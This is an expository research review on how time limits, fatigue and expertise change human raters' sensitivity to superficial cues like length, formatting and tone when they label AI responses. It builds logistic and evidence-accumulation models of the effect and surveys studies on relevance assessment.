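# How Time Pressure, Fatigue and Expertise Change Raters' Susceptibility to Presentation Effects

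## How people label AI responses, and which surface features sway them

A rater is a person, usually paid, who labels, scores or compares items for a company or research team. AI chatbot developers use raters' judgements to train a system towards answers that people prefer, and to decide which of several systems gives better answers. Both uses depend on raters responding to quality, which they do, but raters can also respond to an answer's length, layout, tone and even the side of the screen it appears on.

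### The labeling task

In the standard task, pairwise comparison, a rater reads a prompt (the question or instruction a user typed) and two responses, then picks the better one. Sometimes the rater can choose a tie, and often the rater also records how large the difference is. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, Lambert gives the example of an eight-point scale from early work on Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The scale has no midpoint, so the rater has to favor one response. An absolute rating scores one response on its own, such as 4 out of 5 for helpfulness. An error label marks a specific fault, such as a false statement or an ignored requirement.

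*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that used all of these to build a public dataset of about 40,000 comparisons for the chip maker Nvidia. Under the project's guidelines, raters scored both responses from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity, wordiness and overall helpfulness, and ticked boxes for faults. They then ranked the pair on a scale from the first response being "much better" to the second being "much better", and justified the ranking in a sentence or two. Three to five people judged each pair. The team kept the three judgements closest to each other and threw out pairs on which even those three diverged widely.

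That filter catches careless raters but not a habit that most raters share. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study in which lawyers graded AI-written legal documents, warns that raters may agree closely because they all rely on the same surface features.

Raters fall into three overlapping groups. Crowdworkers sign up through an online platform such as Prolific and usually have no special training for the task. Trained raters have been taught to rate, have practiced it, or have a proven record at it. Domain experts have professional knowledge of the response's subject. A lawyer who is an expert in contracts may be grading AI output for the first time, while a crowdworker may have passed a platform's test for grading it. Wang and colleagues drew on more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions through two contractors, Scale AI and Translated, and required a relevant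 degree for science questions and software engineering experience for code. Estimates of the size of the whole contracted workforce are mostly rough guesses. The Nation (2025) cites a person who works with such raters as estimating that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors.

### How choices become scores

Developers feed the comparisons to a reward model, which is a model that learns to predict which response people will prefer. The usual method goes back to a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each response gets a score r, and the chance that a rater picks response A over response B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

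```
P(rater picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^-(r(A) - r(B)))
```

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until these predicted chances fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. The same formula can rank whole systems by giving each system, rather than each response, a score.

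The formula does not record why a rater chose a response. If raters pick answers because they look tidy, tidiness raises the score just as accuracy does. Lambert makes the broader point that a reward model combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length into a single number, along with any effects of the rater's background and the screen design. Averaging over many raters reduces noise, the variation in labels that favours no particular kind of response, but it does not remove a bias that the raters share.

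### The main cues

A superficial cue is a feature of a response or its display that can affect the label but is irrelevant to the quality the rater is judging. A presentation effect is the change in the label that such a cue causes when quality stays the same.

Suppose someone asks how to stop a wooden door from sticking in summer. Response A reads: "Wood swells in damp air. Find where the door rubs, sand that edge and seal the bare wood." Response B gives the same advice. If the two don't differ in any way that matters, raters should choose B about half the time. If changing B's surface features raises that share to 60%, the presentation effect is ten percentage points.

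- Length. B opens with a sentence on how annoying a sticking door can be, then gives the advice, then repeats it as a summary. The reader learns nothing extra.
- Formatting. B sets out the same steps as a numbered list under a bold heading.
- Confident tone. B promises that sanding "will definitely solve the problem", although its writer has no better grounds for the advice than A's writer has.
- Complex wording. B attributes the trouble to "hygroscopic expansion of the timber" and recommends "abrading the point of contact".
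- Position. B matches A word for word and appears on the right of the screen.

Of these surface features, psychologists have studied position the longest. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings and took the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. None of them mentioned position as a reason. The effect can be smaller when people compare AI responses. In the Nvidia dataset, the average preference was −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3, so the raters as a group leaned to neither side. However, this average can hide individual raters who lean in opposite directions, and the team had already filtered the data for agreement.

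*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studies length, list formatting and jargon. It also covers two features that are harder to classify as purely superficial: sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, and vagueness, where a response touches on many points and explains none. A vague version of the door answer might mention humidity, hinges, paint and the age of the house but include no instruction to sand anything. Because that answer is worse, a rater who picks it has misjudged its content as well as its surface.

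### When a surface feature is part of the quality

The listed cues, apart from position, can also be real merits. If the longer door answer tells the reader to check for a loose hinge before sanding, because it causes the same trouble, the extra length adds useful information, and a rater isn't wrong to prefer it. A numbered list helps someone who is following the steps while working. Confident wording is appropriate when the facts are well established, and a joiner who asks in technical terms may want a technical reply.

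Whether a cue such as list formatting is superficial also depends on the question raters answer. The formatting should not affect their judgment of which answer is more accurate, but it may fairly decide a close choice about which answer they would rather use. A test of the cue's effect has to keep everything else about the responses equal.

Under the guidelines that Wang and colleagues publish, raters should generally prefer a response whose paragraphs, lists or tables make it easier to read. Wordiness and complexity should usually not affect the ranking directly, because padding already counts against a response's clarity and missing information against its completeness. The exception is a tie, where raters should slightly prefer the shorter response. A rater who favours neat tables is therefore following instructions in this project, but the same preference could be a bias in another.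 The raters' written reasons do not settle whether a preference is a bias. Of these reasons, 31.2% contain a word connected with length or detail, such as "concise" or "thorough", but "thorough" may be praise for the content or for the length.

Yang and colleagues had an AI model write legal documents at three intended levels of quality. Lawyers picked the better-made document in 66.9% of comparisons, but the better documents also tended to be longer. To measure the effect of length, the team regenerated the weaker document in some pairs so that it became the longer one, and asked returning lawyers for 300 further judgements. About 66% of the lawyers' original preference above chance was associated with length, assuming that being longer helps a good document as much as being shorter hurts it.

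The paper does not call all of this bias, since careful legal work often needs the space to cover exceptions. That caution is justified, because a regenerated document differs from the old one in more than length, so the comparison does not hold quality fixed as the door example does. Even so, a share that large makes it hard to credit experts' preferences to quality alone.

### Ordinary working conditions

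Papers from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how raters work, though mostly on small academic projects. Besides the lawyers and crowdworkers already mentioned, *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutoring systems, used students and crowdworkers to check its material. *Beyond Fact Retrieval* (2025) hired freelancers to choose the better of two machine-made outlines of a text. *MRMR* (2025), a benchmark for search systems, had people label difficult questions in their own academic major, which takes longer than comparing two responses.

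| Project | Raters | Time and volume | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Practising lawyers | Median of 1.9 minutes per comparison, 4.7 per score against a list of criteria | Some unpaid through their law firms; the authors value the others' time at $125 an hour |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Screened crowdworkers | 3–4 minutes per submission, at most three items per study | $1 per submission, about $15 an hour |
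| Wu | Crowdworkers | 20 pairs in a session | Above the platform's minimum |
| *SafeTutors* | Undergraduates | About 2.5 minutes per single-turn item, 6 per conversation | $5 an hour (doctoral students $15, crowdworkers $10) |
| *Beyond Fact Retrieval* | Freelancers | 40 items in an estimated 30 minutes at most | $5 per 40 items |
| *MRMR* | People with a matching major | 10 minutes per question, 4 per check, a suggested limit of 10 questions a day | $7 an hour, with an adjustment for quality |

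The freelancers' rate works out at 45 seconds per item. A freelancer who keeps to that estimate earns $10 an hour, but because pay is per item, working twice as fast raises that to $20. Hourly pay removes this incentive to work faster, but an employer can still limit the time for each task. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), a blog post that reprints the newspaper's reporting, includes an account from a contracted rater for Google's Gemini models. Her time limit for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response, sometimes more.

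Instructions can also reduce raters' effort. According to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, guidelines for rating Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, in some instances instructed raters to rely on what they knew or a quick web search, without a rigorous fact check. This evidence comes from workers' accounts and fragments of internal documents, so it does not establish what is typical in the industry, but it suggests that commercial rating can be much more hurried than the academic projects in the table.

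An experiment by Wu suggests that raters do not hold the choices they make under such conditions firmly. Wu gave 50 crowdworkers what looked like a normal session of 20 comparisons. On four of the pairs, the page that asked for a reason showed participants the response they had just rejected as if they had chosen it. In 91% of these cases the participant did not object, and many justified the response they had turned down. The experiment did not measure the effect of any cue, but a slight influence could probably have changed a preference that someone can lose track of within a minute.

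### The same leanings in trained models

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested models trained on such labels by changing one feature of a response at a time. To vary length, for example, they had an AI model rewrite an answer to make it longer, then rewrite the result to remove the extra length. Because both versions had been rewritten, any side effects of rewriting should largely cancel out. The team made 100 pairs for each feature, collected three human judgements on each pair and took the majority verdict.

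Reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while human raters preferred it in 33.7%. Models favored the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs and humans in 20.9%. Models and people largely agreed on list formatting. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. These raters mostly did not reward padding, which shows that the direction of a presentation effect is not fixed.

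It is less clear whether the models learned these preferences from people. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one response in a pair used a list, that response won 65.5% of the time, which is consistent with the models learning the preference from the labels. Length fits this explanation less well, since the longer response won 44.6% of the sampled pairs and lost 51.6%. The paper also treats these labels as human choices, but Wang and colleagues describe the same collection as a mixture of datasets labeled by people or language models. Label noise may also contribute. When Wu randomly flipped 30% of the labels in another dataset, the correlation between a response's length and its reward score rose from 0.16 to 0.29, even though random flips favour neither long nor short answers. A fault in a reward model is therefore weak evidence about the raters behind it, and finding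 out what sways raters requires experiments on the raters themselves.

The raters who resisted padding in the perturbation study worked under unusually good conditions. They had passed a screening test, judged no more than three pairs per study, had to write a reason for each choice, and were told to pay close attention. Conditions are different for a contracted rater with a 15-minute timer, a freelancer on the fortieth item, or anyone who cannot tell whether the answer is true. Do a rater's time, tiredness and knowledge change the size of these presentation effects? If so, is it because raters give more weight to the cue or less to the content?

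## What it means for a rater's condition to change a bias

Suppose raters with a short deadline pick the longer of two answers more often than raters with plenty of time. They may have started to treat length as a sign of thoroughness. Or they may care about length no more than before, but read too quickly to notice that the longer answer is wrong. Or the deadline may have made them generally careless, so that more of their choices are close to random. These problems need different remedies, and a simple model helps to separate them.

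### A model with two weights

A small extension of the Bradley-Terry formula splits the gap between two scores into a part due to quality and a part due to a superficial cue:

```
P(rater picks A) = s(a·dq + b·dc),   where s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^-x)
```

Here dq is A's quality minus B's, and dc is the amount of the cue in A minus the amount in B. The quality weight, a, is how strongly a real difference in quality affects the rater's choice, and the cue weight, b, is how strongly the cue affects it. The logistic function, s, turns the sum into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry formula.

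In the earlier example about the sticking door, response A is padded, so dc is 1, and it omits the step of finding where the door rubs, so it is the worse answer and dq is −1. For a rater with a quality weight of 2 and a cue weight of 1, the sum is 2 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −1. Since s(−1) is 27%, this rater picks the padded, worse answer 27% of the time. If both answers contain every step, dq is 0, the sum is 1, and the rater picks the padded answer 73% of the time.

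A deadline, a long session or a lack of knowledge can lower the quality weight, as when a hurried rater skims and misses the omitted step. These conditions can also raise the cue weight, as when a rater who cannot check the facts relies on length instead. Or they can shrink both weights by the same proportion, as added noise does. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, a paper on consumer choice, describes people whose weights are all smaller in this way as simply more random in their choices.

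The table shows how often the rater picks the padded answer in each case.

| Rater | Padded answer is worse | Equal quality | Padded answer is better | b/a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (a = 2, b = 1) | 27% | 73% | 95% | 0.5 |
| Quality weight halved (a = 1, b = 1) | 50% | 73% | 88% | 1 |
| Cue weight doubled (a = 2, b = 2) | 50% | 88% | 98% | 1 |
| Both weights halved (a = 1, b = 0.5) | 38% | 62% | 82% | 0.5 |

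A researcher who tests only pairs in which the padded answer is worse cannot tell a halved quality weight from a doubled cue weight, because both raise errors from 27% to 50%. Noise is just as hard to recognise from these pairs. Noise that halves both weights raises errors to 38%, but so does lowering the quality weight to 1.5 or raising the cue weight to 1.5. Only an error rate above 50% would rule out noise as the sole cause, because noise moves choices towards an even split but never past it.

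Overall accuracy does not help much in distinguishing the three changes either. If the padded answer is worse in half the pairs and better in the other half, the starting rater is right 84% of the time. Accuracy falls to 69% with the lower quality weight, 74% with the higher cue weight and 72% with added noise. These three figures are too close to distinguish in a modest study.

Pairs of equal quality are more informative because the weight on quality drops out of the sum. On these pairs, more weight on the cue raises the rate, noise moves it towards 50%, and less weight on quality doesn't change it. The noisier rater makes more mistakes but shows a smaller presentation effect, 12 percentage points instead of 23.

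With both kinds of pair, a researcher can calculate the weights by converting each rate p to its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which inverts the logistic function. A rate of 73% on equal pairs has log-odds of 1, so b is 1. A rate of 27% on pairs with a worse padded answer has log-odds of −1, which equals b − a, so a is 2.

The ratio b/a is the amount of lost quality that one unit of the cue makes up for. At 0.5, for example, one unit of padding makes up for half a unit of lost quality. Averaging over many raters does not change this ratio.

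### Why leniency cancels within a pair

A tired rater may also become stricter about everything. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides the error in a label into the difficulty of the item, the rater's stable tendencies, and situational noise from causes such as fatigue or distraction. The basic version of its model adds these parts together. General strictness fits that model well, but a change in how much weight the rater gives a cue does not, because its effect depends on which response has the cue.

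Suppose a rater who would normally give two responses 5 and 4 now marks everything down by a point. The scores become 4 and 3, and the first response still leads by one. Each response's score is L + a·q + b·c, where L is the rater's leniency, q is the response's quality, c is its amount of the cue, and a and b are the weights the rater gives to quality and the cue. Subtracting one score from the other removes L. *Multiple Choice*, an econometrics text, gives the general rule that adding the same amount to the value of every option leaves the choice unchanged. If b rises by one, however, a padded response with c = 1 gains a point over a plain response with c = 0.

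Pairwise comparison is therefore a convenient way to study moderators, the conditions that change the size of a presentation effect. Single scores can also work if each rater scores both padded and plain responses, but the ends of the scale can hide the effect. A lenient rater who would give 6 and 5 has to give 5 and 5 on a five-point scale, so the effect of the padding disappears from the scores even though the rater's attention has not changed. A habit of choosing the right-hand answer does not cancel out, because it favors only one of the two answers. Researchers have to treat position as a cue and swap the sides at random.

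A study can show that a condition changes labels without showing that it changes a presentation effect. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) randomly assigned 917 crowdworkers to one of five screen layouts for labeling the same 3,000 tweets. Raters who answered questions about hate speech and offensive language on one screen marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech, compared with 33.5% among raters who labeled their whole batch for hate speech first and then again for offensive language. The layout affected the labels, but the team did not vary any feature of the tweets, so the experiment cannot show whether a layout makes raters more sensitive to a feature such as a swear word.

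### What a valid test needs

Under this model, researchers need to know which response is better, vary the cue separately from quality, assign the rater's condition at random, and estimate how much each weight changes between conditions.

If the longer answer is always the better one, a rater's choices depend only on the sum of the two weights. A rater with a = 2 and b = 1 picks the longer answer 95% of the time, and so does a rater with a = 1 and b = 2, although the second is far easier to mislead with padding. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of AI answers to clinical questions, reports that winning responses were systematically longer than losing ones and calls this a verbosity bias. The comparison did not vary length separately from quality, so some winners may have been longer because they contained more useful information. The legal documents that Yang and colleagues used have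 the same problem.

Researchers can avoid this problem by creating the quality difference themselves. They might take one answer, remove a necessary step from a copy, and then make a padded and a plain version of each, so that both levels of quality appear with and without padding. Asking a second group of raters which answer is better would be a poor substitute, because they may share the preference for longer answers that the study is trying to measure.

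Once the pairs exist, the researchers assign raters to, for example, a short deadline or no deadline, and fit one equation to all the choices:

```
log-odds of picking A = a·dq + b·dc + T·(g·dq + h·dc)
```

T is 1 for raters with the deadline and 0 for the others. The new terms are interactions, where g is the change in the quality weight under the deadline and h is the change in the cue weight. If separate analyses of the two groups find a statistically significant effect of length only among hurried raters, that is not enough to show that the deadline changed the bias. One estimate can fall just above the threshold for significance and the other just below it even when the difference between them is trivial.

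Detecting an interaction also takes a lot of data. In the table, added noise lowers the rate on equal-quality pairs from 73% to 62%. With 100 independent choices in each condition, the margin of error on that difference is about 13 percentage points, larger than the 11-point difference. With 400 choices per condition, the margin falls to about 6 points. Real studies need more choices than this suggests, because many choices come from the same rater and are not independent.

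### When unequal noise looks like a change in bias

Even a well-estimated interaction can mislead. In a simple model, a rater weighs how A and B differ in quality and in cues such as length, with weights a and b, and picks A if the weighted sum plus a random part is above zero. The rater's choices let us estimate a and b only relative to the size of the random part. If the random part doubles, both estimates halve, even though the rater is as drawn to quality and length as before.

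Suppose the cue weight for length is 1 for fresh raters and 0.5 for tired ones. The tired raters may like length just as much but choose less consistently, so the lower weight alone doesn't show that tiredness protects people from length bias.

Allison (1999), in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, shows how this can happen with data on the promotion of 301 male and 177 female biochemists. Each extra published article seemed to raise the odds of promotion by about 8% for men and 4% for women. But every other factor in the model also had a smaller estimated effect for women, as one would expect if unmeasured influences made their promotions harder to predict. When Allison let the amount of unexplained variation differ between the sexes, he could no longer confidently reject the idea that the underlying effects were the same (p = 0.13). Unequal unexplained variation could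 therefore account for the gap, though the underlying effects may still differ.

He advises comparing the weights as ratios. If only the noise changes, every weight shrinks or grows by the same proportion and b/a stays the same, as in the last row of the table. Noise alone can't explain a change in b/a or in the sign of a weight. The ratio can't be calculated from the cue weight alone, so even a researcher interested only in bias has to include pairs that differ in quality.

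The ratio does not show which weight changed. A rater whose quality weight has halved, leaving a = 1 and b = 1, would make the same choices as a rater whose cue weight had doubled, to a = 2 and b = 2, and who had then become noisy enough to halve both. No number of choices can distinguish these two raters. Allison concedes the general point that if all the true effects differ between groups by the same factor, his test attributes the difference to noise.

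How much this matters depends on what the researcher wants to know. Kuha and Mills (2017), in *On Group Comparisons with Logistic Regression Models*, reply to Allison that the problem arises only when the researcher wants to study the hidden impression itself. They examined 84 articles that cited this literature and had yes-or-no outcomes, and none explicitly distinguished the outcome from a hidden quantity behind it. Most were plainly about the outcome itself, such as a death or a marriage.

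Kuha and Mills's argument is stronger for a developer who wants to know what a reward model will learn from the labels, because the two indistinguishable raters produce the same labels and therefore the same model. The difference between the raters matters to someone choosing a remedy, who needs to know whether to help raters read the content or warn them about length. Kuha and Mills suggest that researchers who care about the hidden quantity should measure it in several ways. For raters, that could mean recording how strongly they prefer an answer, or asking them afterwards which answer left out a step.

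Some of what looks like noise may also be another bias. Hess and Train (2017) point out that when people's choices depend heavily on factors outside the model, the estimated weights on the factors inside it are smaller. Suppose a study varies length but does not control tone, and tired raters begin to favour whichever answer sounds more confident. The estimated weights on quality and length may both fall, as if the raters had become more random. But the raters are following a cue that the researchers did not record, and averaging their labels would not remove its effect. Researchers can avoid mistaking this bias for noise by holding tone constant across each pair or varying it deliberately.

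Noise and weights can also change together. Bradley and Daly (1994), in *Use of the logit scaling approach to test for rank-order and fatigue*, analysed interviews with about 300 Stockholm bus commuters who ranked nine versions of a bus service. They treated each ranking as eight successive choices, first the best of nine, then the best of the remaining eight, and so on. For each choice they estimated a scale factor, a single number that multiplies all the weights. In the experiment on fares, punctuality and travel time, the factor fell from 1 for the first choice to 0.73 for the second and 0.24 for the last, which means that people chose much less consistently among the options they liked least.

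Bradley and Daly simulated rankings with constant noise to check that the method had not created this pattern, and the scale factors stayed close to 1. However, a model with separate weights at every step fitted the real data significantly better than one with scale factors alone. The commuters' rankings had become noisier, and the relative importance of the features had also shifted. A study of raters should allow for both changes.

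### Why random assignment matters

A rater's condition moderates a presentation effect when the condition itself changes the effect. This can be hard to establish because slow raters, domain experts and volunteers differ from other raters in many ways. If slow raters show less length bias, the extra time may be responsible, but so may greater care, better reading or more interest in the task. The comparison is confounded if one of these other differences produces the result.

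In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people each compared 60 pairs of short stories, and their median time per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. The team considered whether one very fast rater had been inattentive but kept the data, partly because the rater was an English major and professional reader. Anyone comparing fast and slow raters in this group would also be comparing levels of reading skill.

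*Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) asked people which of two texts a human had written. Those who answered in under 10.6 seconds chose almost at chance, while slower judges leaned towards one of the two groups of texts in the study. Reading for longer may have helped judges notice a difference. But people who did not care may have clicked quickly, or judges may have spent longer on some pairs because the difference was visible. Because the judges set their own pace, the timings cannot show which explanation is right.

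Comparing each rater only with themselves removes stable differences between people, but not differences between items. *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses response times to help train reward models, compares times only within one rater and among texts of similar length, because people have different baseline speeds and longer texts usually take longer to read. When the cue under study is length, a slow response may result from the cue rather than reflect a separate condition of the rater.

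Random assignment breaks these links, provided that raters stay in the study. If half of them quit because of a strict deadline, those who remain may be unusually quick readers. Researchers cannot randomly assign expertise, but they can ask doctors and lawyers to rate both medical and legal answers, and test whether each group resists the cue better in its own field. General differences in care or pay between the professions would then largely cancel out, although the two sets of answers would still have to be equally difficult.

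### Which existing studies qualify

Several recent experiments meet part of this standard. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) varied the length of AI answers that readers judged for correctness, but did not vary the readers' circumstances. It suggests time limits as a next step, partly because longer answers took more effort to read.

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) reports the opposite arrangement. It varied how much time people had and when they could use a language model, and people with sufficient time were better at evaluating the relevance, trustworthiness and stance of material. This is consistent with a higher quality weight, or less noise, among people with more time. The experiment had no superficial cue, so it gives no estimate of the cue weight.

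*Generics in science communication* (2026) comes closest to crossing a cue with expertise, by having laypeople and scientists rate research conclusions in different wordings. Across the wordings, psychologists rated the conclusions' impact slightly lower than laypeople did, which is a difference in strictness. Testing for moderation would mean checking whether a change of wording affected psychologists' ratings less than laypeople's. Even a clear difference in that effect might not be due to psychologists' expertise.

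*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) shows the value of including both good and bad content. As participants worked through a series of questions, they followed a deceptive AI model less often but followed a truthful one about as often as before. Noise alone would not normally produce that pattern. In the two-weight model, following truthful advice depends on a + b and following deceptive advice depends on b − a. If a + b stays level while b − a falls, the quality weight a has risen and the cue weight b has fallen. This reading is speculative, because the AI's arguments contained far more than a superficial cue, and participants became more experienced as well as more tired.

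No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned raters to different conditions while also varying a superficial cue in AI responses of known quality. The closest designs are persuasion experiments in psychology, where researchers can write strong and weak arguments for the same proposal, attribute them to a more or less impressive source, and randomly distract some of the readers. Applying these experiments' results to AI labeling requires assuming that padding or a bulleted list influences a paid rater much as a source's status influences a laboratory volunteer.

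## Time pressure and time taken

In several experiments, people judged documents, answers or pictures under time limits, and the limits often did less harm than one might expect. A rater can see at a glance which of two answers is longer, while finding a factual error can take minutes, so hurried raters might rely more on the features they can see at once. None of the experiments measured whether a shorter limit made a superficial cue more influential, and most recorded only how often people were right.

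### Why a rater is quick or slow

Raters can be quick or slow for several reasons, which may affect their judgement differently.

- An imposed deadline. The software hides the material or closes the task after a set time, though the rater may answer sooner.
- Pay by the item. The rater may read as slowly as she likes, but each extra minute lowers her hourly wage.
- The rater's own pace. She may answer quickly because the choice is easy, because she reads fast, because she doesn't care, or because she has sped up over a long session.
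- A forced delay. The software refuses an answer until a set time has passed, such as the 20 seconds that Wu and Aji imposed on raters of AI answers.

Pay by the item is common, and Lim, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, note that a flat rate per task is the default on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a large platform for small online jobs. A bonus for correct answers does not necessarily remove the incentive to rush. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, paid people $0.15 per two-option question, plus a $0.40 bonus for a correct answer to discourage guessing. Someone who took 90 seconds per question and got 65% right earned about $16.40 an hour, but someone who guessed after 15 seconds would have averaged $0.35 per question, or $84 an hour. Easy check questions were probably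 the stronger deterrent, because anyone who kept scoring below 60% on them lost access to the task. Neither team compared pay schemes, so their results do not show how paying by the item changes a presentation effect.

Without random assignment, response times can even make extra time look harmful when it helps. Lim and colleagues randomly assigned 30 crowdworkers to see photographs of dogs for 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds each and then pick the breed. Accuracy was 88% at 0.1 seconds, 98% at 1 second and 96% at 2.5 seconds, so the first extra 0.9 seconds helped. They also analysed older data from people who had classified small pictures of frogs, trucks and other things at their own pace. In that data, 2,425 people had spent longer, on average, on the pictures they got wrong, and only 118 had spent longer on those they got right. This is probably because hard pictures take longer.

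The slight drop at 2.5 seconds may be chance, since each group had only ten people. But the viewing time was also a forced delay, because nobody could answer until it ended, and four people in the group with the longest viewing time complained about the wait.

### Deciding on less evidence

Psychologists often model a quick choice as a running total of evidence. Suppose the total goes up when the rater notices something in favour of the longer answer and down when she notices something in favour of the shorter one. She picks the longer answer if the total reaches +k and the shorter one if it reaches −k. The drift, v, is the average movement per unit of time, and random noise with a variance of one per unit of time is added to it. If the total starts at x, the chance that she picks the longer answer is:

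```
P(longer) = (1 - exp(-2v(x + k))) / (1 - exp(-4vk))
```

A hurried rater settles for less evidence, which means a smaller k.

In the sticking-door example, the padded answer omitted the step of finding where the door rubs. Its content counts against it, so let the drift v be −0.5. Length could influence the rater in two ways. She may see before reading that one answer is longer and start with a slight lean towards it, say x = 0.3. Or length may count a little at every moment, perhaps because each extra sentence strikes her as thorough, which might change the drift from −0.5 to −0.3.

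The table shows how often she picks the longer, worse answer. The decision times are averages for a rater whom length does not influence.

| Thresholds | Decision time | Length has no influence | Length gives a head start | Length counts throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±2 | 3.0 | 12% | 17% | 23% |
| ±1 | 0.9 | 27% | 42% | 35% |
| ±0.5 | 0.2 | 38% | 71% | 43% |

If length gives a head start, it adds 5 percentage points to the patient rater's errors and 34 to the most hurried rater's. If it counts throughout the decision, it adds 11 points for the patient rater and 5 for the most hurried. Decisions in the bottom row are extremely hasty, more than ten times as fast as in the top row, but the two patterns already diverge at ±1.

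The same difference appears in the quality weight and the cue weight. When the total starts at zero, the log-odds of picking the longer answer are 2vk, so the effect of anything that acts through the drift is proportional to k. If length acts this way, haste shrinks both weights by the same factor, as added noise does, and the ratio b/a stays the same. If length instead gives the longer answer a head start, the quality weight still falls to a quarter between the top row and the bottom one, but the shift in log-odds due to length grows from 0.4 to 1.4.

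Haste can also make a rater skim and take in less of the content per second. Suppose her thresholds stay at ±2 but her drift halves to −0.25. She then picks the worse answer 27% of the time without a head start and 34% with one. Length adds 7 percentage points, not much more than before, and most of her extra errors come from missing the content. Making the omitted step easier to notice would help her more than a warning about length, which would address only a small part of the problem.

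The prediction therefore depends on when a cue takes effect. Length, lists and position on the screen are visible before the rater starts reading, so they could easily give a head start. She notices confident tone and jargon only as she reads each sentence, so they are more likely to act through the drift. If so, a deadline for reading should make raters more likely to favour long or tidy answers, but no more likely to favour confident ones.

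A deadline may instead mainly reduce the time for fact-checking. The Google contractor whose limit fell to 15 minutes had to judge responses of about 500 words each. Reading two of them takes roughly four minutes at an ordinary pace, so the shorter limit probably left her enough time to read but less to check. A confident tone has already influenced a rater in her position before she starts checking, so it could also give a response a head start.

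### Judging search results against the clock

The most detailed experiments on time limits come from search engine research, which uses human labels of how relevant a document is to a query. *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* (Maddalena, Basaldella et al., 2016) found that time limits could even improve these labels. Crowdworkers in the United States and India rated the relevance of news articles on a four-level scale. The researchers compared the workers' majority verdicts with existing labels from more careful judges, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

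Maddalena, in *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, a doctoral thesis, gives the full designs of the four experiments.

In the first experiment, raters took as long as they liked, and half of the judgements took 13 seconds or less. The second gave each rater eight articles, with a limit of 30 seconds for the first two, then 15, 7 and finally 3 seconds. Agreement among American raters was 0.43 at 30 seconds, 0.52 at 15, 0.51 at 7 and 0.39 at 3. It was probably low at 30 seconds because raters were inexperienced, as those articles always came first. The third experiment reused the articles from the first and gave each rater a single limit of 15 or 30 seconds, but raters could answer early. In the fourth, the article stayed on the screen for a fixed time and raters could not answer until it disappeared.

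| Condition | Agreement, US raters | Agreement, Indian raters |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| At most 15 seconds | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| At most 30 seconds | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Exactly 6 seconds | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Exactly 25 seconds | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Exactly 30 seconds | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Exactly 50 seconds | 0.48 | 0.49 |

A time limit alone hardly changed agreement with these labels. Agreement clearly improved only when the software also stopped people from answering early. With the same 30-second limit, American raters' agreement was 0.47 when they could answer early and 0.61 when they could not, although Indian raters' agreement barely differed. The forced delay may therefore explain more of the benefit than the limit does. These results come from separate experiments, so differences between the participants could also contribute.

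Maddalena and colleagues recommend 25 to 30 seconds per article, but the evidence for that exact range is noisy. American raters did about as well at 21.5 seconds (0.60) as at 30, and worse at 25. The team also varied the number of raters, from 25 per article at 6 seconds to three at 50 seconds, to keep the total rating time the same. This is a sensible way to compare durations on a fixed budget, but it favours the shortest times because having more raters reduces noise. When the team used three raters at every duration, agreement rose with time until about 30 seconds and then levelled off.

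In the untimed experiment, Maddalena found no correlation between an article's length and how long people spent on it. If raters of AI responses behave the same way, they examine a smaller share of a long answer than of a short one, and are more likely to miss errors in the long one. That would lower the quality weight for long answers even if the rater had no preference for length. The experiments did not test this or vary any superficial cue.

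In *The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior*, Rahbariasl (2018) ran a more controlled version in a laboratory at the University of Waterloo. The 48 participants, nearly all students, each judged whether 120 news documents were relevant, with time limits of 15, 30 and 60 seconds in a balanced order. Half the documents were full articles and half were paragraph-long excerpts. Accuracy was 70%, 70% and 72% at the three limits, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.18).

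The totals were similar, but the kind of mistake changed with the time limit. Participants wrongly called 30% of irrelevant documents relevant under the 15-second limit, 26% under the 30-second limit and 23% under the 60-second limit, a highly significant trend. They correctly recognised 68%, 64% and 64% of the relevant documents, with no significant difference. Participants were therefore readier to answer "relevant" when they had less time. Rahbariasl describes the opposite, that people became more liberal with more time, but the formula behind that statement lacks a minus sign.

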